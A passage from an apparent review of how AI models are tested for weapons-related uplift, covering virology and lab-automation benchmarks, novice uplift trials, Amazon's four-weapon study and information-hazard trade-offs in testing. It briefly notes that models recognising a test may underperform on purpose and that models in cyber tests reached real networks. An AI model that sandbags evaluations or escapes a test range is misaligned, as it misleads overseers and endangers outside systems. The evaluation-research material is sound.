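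Specialists averaged 22% on questions about their own specialities, which is strangely low. SecureBio points out that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review. Individual experts were poor at predicting that consensus, while models, which have learned from scattered papers, patents and forum posts, were surprisingly good at it. This could be very useful to a researcher, who would otherwise have to ask several colleagues. But some of the questions may have more than one defensible answer, so an expert could be marked wrong for advice that would work in the laboratory. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and has raised the problem of how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard for comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra matches expert consensus nearly three times as often as a typical virologist, but this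 doesn't show that it is three times as good at virology.

Leading models have outscored experts on VCT for almost three years, so beating experts also no longer distinguishes one from another. In a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher described many biology tests as "pretty much saturated".

### From answers to tasks

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do some of the work themselves rather than only advise on it. It gave eight models software tools and practical problems in molecular biology. In one task, the model designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. In another, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces. Both tasks are routine in research. A computer checks the results against fixed criteria.

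The human comparison group had doctorates in biology or equivalent experience, and at least two years of programming. They had up to five hours for each task and were not allowed to use AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.33 on the design task and 0.20 on the robot task. The models all beat the median expert, averaging between 0.70 and 1.00 on the design task and between 0.51 and 1.00 on the robot task, excluding attempts they refused.

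This result is weaker than it sounds for the design task. Only twelve experts attempted it, and the published averages and rankings imply that seven scored zero or very close to it, four scored about 0.75, and one got full marks. The median expert therefore scored about zero, and the experts who managed the task at all did about as well as the weaker models. Liu and colleagues suspect that the format lowered the experts' scores. The test required code, whereas a biologist would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand, and several submissions contained programming errors. This is less of a problem for the robot task, because controlling the robot requires writing a program anyway. Even the weakest model outscored nearly all of the nine experts on that task.

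Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using a standard commercial kit and harmless DNA. A person set up the robot, told OpenAI's o4-mini-high model where everything was, and passed any error messages back to the model until its program ran. The robot joined the DNA correctly in all three experiments. By the same one-sided 95% bound as for the cyber ranges, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. The experiments are direct evidence that a model's written output can work on physical material, which a quiz cannot provide. However, they cover only one well-documented procedure and relied on a person to set up the robot.

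Digital work needs less of that human help. SecureBio also tests whether a model can rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers that describe them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 78% and 107% on these tasks, and some of its rebuilt tools did better than the published originals.

### OpenAI's new tests for GPT-6.2

Because models already do well on established procedures, OpenAI has begun testing for skills closer to original research. The system card for GPT-6.2, the safety report that accompanies its release, includes several new biology tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the designs of these tests but not the scores.

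Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict how an experiment will turn out. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and the model estimates the probability that each experiment supports a given hypothesis. Using unpublished results ensures that the model hasn't seen the answers, but it also makes the sample very small, so luck alone could easily move a model's hit rate by ten percentage points. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and grades accuracy and novelty separately.

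A third test, by Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work. The model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without any guidance after the start. This is a proxy task, meaning a harmless task that requires much the same skills as a harmful one. The test assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few attackers would have, and a simulation can include only the mistakes its designers thought of. OpenAI admits that it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result. Anthropic described the same weakness in its 2024 call, in which experts decided what a high score meant only after seeing it.

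OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of the model without safeguards would suggest dangerous ideas. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacks specialised knowledge, and reported that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. Two people's judgement is weak evidence, and an expert who gave the model more guidance might have got more dangerous ideas from it. But the finding is consistent with the task-based results, in which models did best where a documented method existed.

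OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capability, one level below "Critical". Roughly, High covers help for novices with known threats, and Critical covers help for experts with new ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, noted that results had slipped slightly on the High-level biology tests and improved slightly on balance on the Critical-level ones. He doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating but was not confident, partly because models that recognise a test may underperform on purpose.

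### Chemical, radiological and nuclear tests

Far less is public about the other weapons in Anthropic's call. OpenAI combines biology and chemistry in one category, but the headings for High and Critical tests in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) mention only biological capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists eight tests in the combined category, and none is named as a chemistry test.

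WMDP's chemistry questions are the main public exception, and companies have said little about how they use them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three company reports against a list of what readers need to interpret a test. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used WMDP, met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any of its tests, even counting criteria met only in part. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23.

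Some evidence about chemistry comes from outside the benchmarks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes systems built on GPT-4, a much older model, that planned and ran chemical reactions on automated equipment. It also describes a drug-discovery model that researchers repurposed to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. To turn one of these into a weapon, someone would still have to make the substance, keep it stable and deliver it. None of the benchmarks or company reports described here gives a score for radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies and governments may test for these in private, so the lack of scores here is not evidence that the risk is low.

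Biology probably dominates these tests partly because a transmissible disease can spread far beyond the place of release, so a small group could do enormous harm with it. Li and colleagues concentrated WMDP's biology questions on agents that cause such diseases because they expected most of the emerging risk to come from advances that make these agents easier to obtain or modify. Biology is also easier to test in the open, since medical researchers use many of the relevant methods every day, and testers can write questions about harmless versions. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, require scarce and closely guarded material, which a model's advice doesn't supply, and secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to write good questions or check the answers.

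### From a test score to a weapon

Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, has reviewed the biosecurity tests as a whole. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, is concerned mainly with what they measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. The distance is easier to judge if one writes out the argument that leads from "this model beats experts on the test" to "this model could help someone make a weapon". It needs at least four premises:

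1. The test compares the model fairly with experts, and the answers it counts as right are right.
2. Skill at the stand-in carries over to the real work.
3. That work is a large part of what stops people from making a weapon.
4. Someone who wants a weapon can get the model's help and turn it into results.

Some of these comparisons between models and experts are fairer than others. VCT gave experts questions in their own specialities, but its answer key is open to dispute. ABC-Bench made biologists work in an unfamiliar way. These flaws weaken the claim that models are better than experts. They matter less to whether models can help beginners, because a model doesn't need to outperform a virologist to help someone who has no virologist to ask.

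It is much less certain whether skill carries over to the laboratory. The robot experiments suggest that it does for one routine procedure. For weapons work in general, Chan and colleagues conclude that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier in controlled laboratory studies. They warn that benchmark performance does not establish the ability to complete an experiment from start to finish. They also report an opposing analysis, according to which people overstate the barrier of unwritten know-how. The VCT results give that view some support, because models evidently learned much supposedly unwritten knowledge from written sources. Models can't acquire manual dexterity from written sources, although automation may make it less necessary.

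The third premise concerns what the tests leave out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states, "Severe harm requires a chain of successful steps". If a project has four independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole project has about a 6% chance. A model that raises one step's chance to 95% raises the project's chance to only about 12%. If one of the other steps has a 1% chance, the project's chance can't exceed 1%, however good the model's advice on the rest.

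By the same arithmetic, help with general troubleshooting could matter more than excellent help with a single step. Raising all four steps from 50% to 70% would roughly quadruple the chance of success, to 24%. SecureBio argues that VCT covers the problems on which people are most likely to fail without experienced guidance, so it is at least aimed at the right kind of help. But the test uses standard methods from beneficial research and, in SecureBio's words, "does not measure hazardousness per se". No public test covers the whole chain. Liu and colleagues chose tasks that correspond to steps on one possible path to harm, and they say that many steps are missing.

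The last premise depends on who is asking. A beginner may not know which question to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. SecureBio partly accepts this objection but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner far enough to run into problems that expert advice can help with. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the replies. Groups with the resources of a state may gain proportionally less because they already have specialists, though a small improvement could matter more in their hands. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) criticise American policy for measuring danger by the computing power used in training. They argue that no single number can represent the capability, intent and context on which weaponisation depends,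 an objection that also applies to test scores.

Safeguards make the help harder to get. When Turner used AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model he tried eventually refused, and he finished the check himself. This is only an anecdote, and Turner had no interest in getting around the refusals. But the two open-weight models in ABC-Bench refused very little and still beat the median expert.

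The argument is therefore most plausible for a trained biologist with a laboratory, who would save time and avoid some mistakes, and least plausible for a novice working alone. Yet companies would most like to rule out helping novices, because there are so many more of them. In its 2025 system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could provide meaningful help, but it still treated the model as High for biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards.

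## Does access to AI help non-experts in controlled trials?

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools. Those with the model have to work out what to ask, notice mistakes in its replies and carry out its advice. A benchmark doesn't test these steps, because experts write the questions and the model only answers them. A model that beats experts on a benchmark may still produce no uplift, either because its users can't apply its answers or because they would have done just as well with a search engine.

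Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, cautions against treating a score for one ability as proof of a similar ability. For example, a model that spots errors planted in a published laboratory procedure may be little help to someone whose own experiment has failed.

### What researchers have to settle first

Studies define "non-expert" differently. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) accepted people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study for Amazon, mostly required at least one college course in a relevant science but no completed degree. Anthropic's June 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos 5 applied the term to chemists with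 doctorates, apparently because they had no background in weapons. A result for one of these groups may not hold for the others.

The control group's tools matter just as much. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so a control group with ordinary web search would be using AI too. Hong and colleagues blocked both these summaries and chatbots. Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker. This comparison measures how much AI in general has added. A company deciding whether to release one more model might also want a comparison with the best open-weight model, which attackers can already download.

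Researchers also have to decide how large an effect would matter, because a big enough trial can detect a trivial effect. Gupta and colleagues required a difference to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the rating scale. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the participants started work, and their analysis plan before learning who had been in which group. Without this registration, a team that measures five tasks in several ways can report whichever comparison looks best. Hong and colleagues lowered one pass mark after the laboratory work had ended, but they still didn't know which group the change would favour.

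### Early trials of attack planning

RAND, an American research institute, published a trial in 2024 that compared plans for biological attacks. According to Gupta and colleagues, RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one RAND found 64% of the time. With only 15 teams, RAND could have missed a substantial effect.

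OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 in the same year had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. It also found gains too small to be statistically significant, though they were larger for the biologists. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. RAND's models dated from summer 2023, and its participants used public versions that sometimes refused to help.

### The Active Site trial

A written plan may look good and still fail in the laboratory, so a few groups have tested laboratory work directly. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot for Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten novices, too few to give a clear answer. Hong and colleagues ran a far larger trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

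Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked in Active Site's laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The novices were randomly assigned to two groups, with 77 using AI models and the internet and 76 using the internet alone. They attempted five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main outcome was whether they completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

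The participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and teach themselves to use the equipment. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but could not post questions or message anyone for help. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

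Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The risk ratio divides the first rate by the second:

(4/77) ÷ (5/76) = 0.0519 ÷ 0.0658 ≈ 0.79

Novices with AI were 21% less likely to finish than those in the internet group, but if two more of them had succeeded, the ratio of completion rates would have been 1.18 and AI would have appeared to help. Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for this ratio. Since 6.6% of the internet group finished, those limits correspond to completion rates with AI of about 1.6% and 17%. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing novices' chances of finishing by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

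The interval is this wide because so few people finished. A common approximation puts the standard error of the log ratio at √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76), or about 0.65, and nearly all of that comes from the two small counts, 4 and 5. This approximation gives an interval of 0.22 to 2.83, though Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts. With ten times as many participants but the same nine successes, the interval would have been about as wide.

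When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of participants to finish without AI and 40.4% to finish with it, or about 14 and 31 people. Given the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The result is more informative in percentage points. A standard method for small counts gives a plausible range for the difference from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that the rate would rise 15 points, from 12% without AI to 27% with it. The trial makes a gain that large very unlikely for these models and these novices. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. He gives a 15-point gain as an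 example of a future trial result that would have implications for policy.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a much larger, fivefold uplift. This estimate rests on judgement rather than data, but it suggests that the forecasters saw novices' laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles to an attack.

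### Partial progress

Because so few people completed the whole sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks, using a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that a novice with AI would be 1.42 times as likely as one without it to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence. This is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would provide, because the researchers chose the method after the main result had proved uninformative.

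The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. An attacker has no fixed deadline, so someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen. But a person who reaches the last step quickly and then keeps failing at it is no closer to a working result.

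Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Heavier users of AI were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture, although sending a photo can be a good way to ask what went wrong in an experiment.

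The trial could understate how much AI can help an attacker, because the novices had little practice with the models and the models were those of mid-2025. But the work was also easier than it would be outside the trial. Active Site supplied the materials and a fully equipped laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately, without having to carry their own products from one step to the next. These conditions helped both groups, so they probably inflated the completion rates more than they distorted the comparison between the groups.

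### How much of the failure came from bad advice?

Models help novices a great deal with biology tasks that can be done on a computer, without a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of these tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability.

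One explanation for the difference between these results and Active Site's is that laboratory work requires manual skill, which text cannot teach. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published evidence for another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on DNA assembly, the one task in which that group had finished slightly behind.

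Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, a problem that a model can solve from text alone. In the original analysis, 60 people with AI requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and only 12 went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their final attempt, and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. Many people had ordered several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones, so the original analysis overstated how many had a good plan and then failed at the bench.

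That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% when the 12 are counted out of 56. If all 60 had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The true number would probably be lower, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 41% rate is wide, from about 26% to 59%.

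The 41% figure covers only people who had AI, so it doesn't show that they did better than the internet group would have done with an equally good plan. But it does make the original trial less reassuring. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A barrier made up partly of wrong advice would have shrunk as the models improved, even if the novices became no more skilled.

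### Is hands-on skill a lasting barrier?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, such as how to tell when cells look unhealthy. If virology requires tacit knowledge that takes years to acquire, even perfect written advice from a model will not make a beginner a competent virologist.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They separate routine work, which people can learn from instructions and practice, from the judgement of an experienced scientist. Their estimates of how long each kind takes to learn are as follows:

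| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only basic skills, so the years it takes to develop expert judgement offer less protection than people assume. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students a year, some still at school, enter an international engineering biology competition.

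These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of those people had teachers. Active Site's novices had none, and their results were mixed. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But so many participants failed the first test of pipetting, the most basic skill, that the organisers added an easier standard on the second day. Of the 29 people who had a workable plan for assembling DNA, 17 still failed at the task.

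The trial was also too short to show whether the barrier lasts. Its 39 sessions totalled 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. Jia and colleagues themselves estimate that an unsupervised beginner would need weeks to months just to run a procedure reliably, so both sides should expect low completion rates after 156 hours. A longer trial could distinguish between the two views. If novices with good written advice kept improving over six months, the need for hands-on skill would delay them rather than stop them. If they levelled off, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

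AI might also affect some of these skills more than others. Models do well on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting, which is one of the slowest skills to learn. They can help little with manual technique, but people learn that fastest. This would favour Jia and colleagues' view if novices can describe a failed experiment well enough to get a useful answer. Hong and colleagues doubt this, because novices often don't know which details matter or what to ask next. Their evidence comes from 2025 models, though, and Rodriguez and colleagues' finding about badly worded questions suggests that this obstacle has since become smaller. But Jia and colleagues belong to SecureBio, as does most of the team behind the reanalysis, so the two pieces don't independently support the same conclusion.

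### Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon

Most uplift trials concern biology, but Gupta and colleagues covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in one study of an unreleased model. They invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants, each of whom wrote a plan for a fictional attacker in one of the four areas. Nobody carried out any part of a plan. Experts in the science and in the practical side of such attacks rated the plans without knowing which had involved a model.

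Gupta and colleagues divided the participants in each area into three groups, with between 35 and 49 people in each:

- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second.
- The control group planned without the model on the first day and then stopped.
- The treatment group planned with the model from the start, also for one day.

With this design, Gupta and colleagues could measure two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the improvement when people use a model to write a plan from scratch. They measured it by comparing the treatment group with everyone who had planned without the model on the first day. Revisionist uplift is the improvement when people use a model to revise an existing plan. They measured it by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

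In the revisionist comparison, nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so any improvement could come from the model or from another day's work. The generative comparison doesn't have this problem. Under the study's rule, uplift counted as "material" only if the same measure improved in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of its scale. Requiring both guards against mistaking the effect of extra time for help from the model.

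Only the radiological plans met this standard. The clearest gains were in the technical quality of plans that people wrote with the model from the start. Chemical plans improved in their practical aspects on revision, but not in their science. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. Because the rule is strict and the groups were small, these negative results don't rule out moderate help. In at least one area, generative and revisionist uplift were both significant but in opposite directions, so a study that measured only one of them would have been misleading.

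The study also shows that good advice from a model doesn't always produce uplift. The raters judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The chemistry participants may have been unable to use what the model told them, or may have found equally good information online. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. The first would be less reassuring, because people can get better at using a model.

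Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model further and updating its content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test. That test shows that people got less help from the model with these safeguards in place, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the underlying ability. The experts' ratings are also only predictions based on written plans, and a highly rated plan could still fail for the kinds of practical reasons that stopped most of Active Site's novices.

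### Trials with 2026 models

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to be public. Most of the recent human trials come from Anthropic, and their participants are usually trained scientists doing written tasks rather than lab work.

For its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no weapons or defence background, to write a complete procedure for a difficult virological task within 16 hours. Twelve used Mythos Preview, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make it fail. Procedures written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. They were also significantly better than those of the internet group. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be notable. No participant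 produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

Mythos Preview also attempted the task five times without a human partner and averaged 4.0 critical failures. Five attempts are too few to show that it does better alone, but the biologists evidently added little, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding with novices. An earlier model, Opus 4.5, had averaged 5.6 critical failures in a previous round, fewer than its successor. Opus 4.5's users had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, and the extra day may explain part of the difference between the models.

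Two months later Anthropic ran a chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5 in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the internet group, mostly at a moderate level, but the control group was so small that one unusually weak or strong chemist could have changed the result. A biology trial used five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and a skilled AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers found critical gaps in every team's plan.

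Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, for a harmless exercise in protecting a crop from disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists. Two of the three non-specialist teams outscored all the specialist teams, and Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialist teams would take the top two places about one time in five, so the result is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion. But with only six teams, it is also consistent with specialists having a real advantage that was hidden by chance. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and a newer model, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team had AI help, so neither exercise directly measured how much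 that help improved the results. The graders estimated that the first set of plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but they had no control group to compare against.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while those who didn't carried them forward. The errors included figures that turned out to be guesses and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Rodriguez and colleagues found the same problem in the 2025 transcripts, and Mythos 5.1 is more than a year newer than the model used there. The exercises had no control group, so they show an obstacle for novices but not how much uplift remains.

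Anthropic has expressed more concern in public than its trial results alone would suggest. In August it wrote that its assessments showed that Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" in biology. This is consistent with the trial results, because a plan with critical gaps can still be much better than the one its author would have written alone, and an expert might be able to close those gaps. Trials that measure only whether a novice finishes the task will not detect this kind of help. The METR author argues that researchers should start piloting trials with expert teams now, although experts are harder to recruit and success in original research is harder to define.

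Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about what large biology benchmarks cost, but a team of four worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and Anthropic now says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. METR's author proposes running large trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between. If a trial then found more uplift than expected, the company could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. A developer could not do this with an open-weight model, because it cannot take back the weights once they are released.

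## How can dangerous abilities be tested without helping attackers or causing harm?

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can create one, because testers need to know what a correct answer looks like. Suppose a bakery wants to find out whether an AI model can work out its secret recipe. It could ask the model for the recipe and compare the reply with the original. But the answer key would then contain the recipe, so anyone who obtained the key could learn the recipe without the model. If the bakery asked about ordinary bread instead, it would reveal no secrets but would learn much less about whether the model can work out the secret recipe.

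In weapons tests, dangerous information can end up in places besides the answer key. Well-chosen questions show which steps matter. If the model does well, the transcript contains the harmful material, and in an uplift trial the participants' notes may contain it too. In Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon, 527 people wrote plans for fictional attackers, which left the researchers with hundreds of attack plans to keep secure. Cyber tests also carry a more direct danger, because a model attacking a practice network may reach a real one, as happened several times in 2026.

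Testers have published several ways of reducing these risks. All of them make the test less realistic, harder for outsiders to check, or both.

### Related knowledge and expert review

Testers can ask about knowledge close to the dangerous material while leaving out the material itself, as the WMDP benchmark does. Anyone can download its questions, run them on a model and criticise them, but testers have to assume that a model's score reflects what it knows about the omitted material.

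That assumption is reasonable for a model trained on ordinary scientific text, since many of the same sources teach both. It is weaker when a developer has deliberately changed what a model knows. If the developer removed the most dangerous documents from the training data but kept the ordinary science, the model could score well on WMDP and still know little that would help with a weapon. Developers can also use unlearning, a technique for removing knowledge from a trained model, and WMDP was designed to measure how well it works. But if the unlearning targets the kind of question WMDP contains, a low score may show only that the model has lost the tested material, and the model could still know dangerous things that the benchmark leaves out.

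Someone also has to decide which questions are safe to publish. Sensitive and export-controlled material was filtered out of WMDP before its release. This review protects against obvious mistakes, but it needs people who already know the dangerous material, and they don't always agree. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, in which experts differed considerably over how serious AI's biological threats were and what to do about them.

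A reviewer who judges questions one at a time can also miss what they reveal together. The design principles behind ABC-Bench, the benchmark of practical biology tasks, illustrate the difficulty. Liu and colleagues list seven principles for such tests. The first is to measure abilities that could help someone cause serious biological harm "while minimizing information hazards". The others are to:

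- test models as agents, with the software tools they would normally have;
- cover a diverse range of abilities;
- choose tasks that correspond to successive steps on a path to harm;
- score results by objective, reproducible rules;
- make the tests quick to run;
- specify the human baseline precisely.

The principle about successive steps conflicts with the first one. If a benchmark covered every step, testers could estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path, which is what they most want to know. But publishing the full set of tasks in order would also show attackers the path. ABC-Bench has only three tasks, which limits both what it can measure and what it reveals to attackers. Liu and colleagues say that future versions could cover more steps.

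Objective scoring has a similar drawback. An attacker could use the checking program for a harmful task to find out whether an attempt had worked, so testers can't give it to everyone as they could for a harmless task. Automatic checking, which ABC-Bench uses, is still faster and more consistent than human grading, and it avoids storing a perfect answer to every question.

### Harmless proxy tasks

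Testers can also use proxy tasks, such as the work with a harmless virus in the Active Site trial. That way, nobody has to make anything dangerous, and researchers can watch people do the work instead of judging written plans. They can also publish more of what happened.

It is hard to know how well a result on the proxy predicts performance on the real task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test establishes a lower bound on what the model can do. If a model answers 60% of a random sample of cybersecurity questions correctly, testers can also predict roughly how it will do on other questions from the same set. But they can't predict performance on a weapon from performance on a harmless virus in the same way, because the weapon task doesn't belong to the set they sampled.

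A proxy task can be easier or harder than the real project it stands in for. The real project may be harder because the materials are scarce and the people involved have to work in secret and protect themselves. The proxy may be harder in ways unrelated to weapons, such as the coding that ABC-Bench required of biologists.

Chan and colleagues recommend measuring five things separately: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, doing the physical work, and recovering from failure. Each proxy then has to resemble only one part of the real project, though testers would still have to decide how the parts combine. Chan and colleagues also warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory trials, because these measure different things.

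An easier improvement is for testers to write down their assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual process, in which testers work out how a model could cause harm, then design proxy tasks to estimate its ability to do so. The paper argues that regulators need the assumptions behind this process to be explicit. For example, testers would state why they expect someone who can grow a harmless virus to be able to grow a dangerous one. Other specialists could then dispute that claim without seeing any hazardous test questions.

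### Can anyone measure whether a proxy is valid?

Vaccaro and colleagues propose putting a number on it. In their example framework, experts rate every task on 18 features, such as its complexity, the biology it requires, the tools involved and how easily others could detect it. A formula combines the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score, S. Researchers then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks, and see how often uplift on one task predicts uplift on the other. From those results they can estimate the probability that a proxy with a given similarity is valid:

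P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁S))

The parameters β₀ and β₁ determine how quickly the probability rises with similarity. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which planning how to make a harmless protein stands in for planning how to acquire biological materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. They give the two tasks a similarity S of 0.78 and set β₀ to 0.75 and β₁ to 1.59. This makes β₀ + β₁S about 1.99, and the formula gives a predicted validity of 0.88.

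Vaccaro and colleagues chose these parameters to illustrate the calculation, and say that real values would have to come from experiments. Because the experts' ratings are hypothetical too, the 0.88 is not evidence that this proxy, or any other, works.

The worked example also uses a weak definition of "valid". A proxy counts as valid if its uplift has a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the target task, so differences in one measure may account for as little as about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25² ≈ 0.06). Elsewhere in the paper, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which the proxy would have to account for more than 25% of the variation, equivalent to a correlation above 0.5. A proxy with a correlation of 0.4 would meet the first standard but not the second.

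Researchers can't estimate the parameters for dangerous tasks without measuring uplift on some of them, which proxies are supposed to make unnecessary. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest showing first that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, then extending the finding to less similar ones. This is sensible, because a proxy that failed to predict performance even on other harmless tasks would be a poor guide to weapons work. But applying the proxy to the harmful task would still be an extrapolation. If some feature matters only for real weapons work and the experts left it out of their ratings, testing on harmless tasks would not reveal the omission.

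### Withholding questions and details

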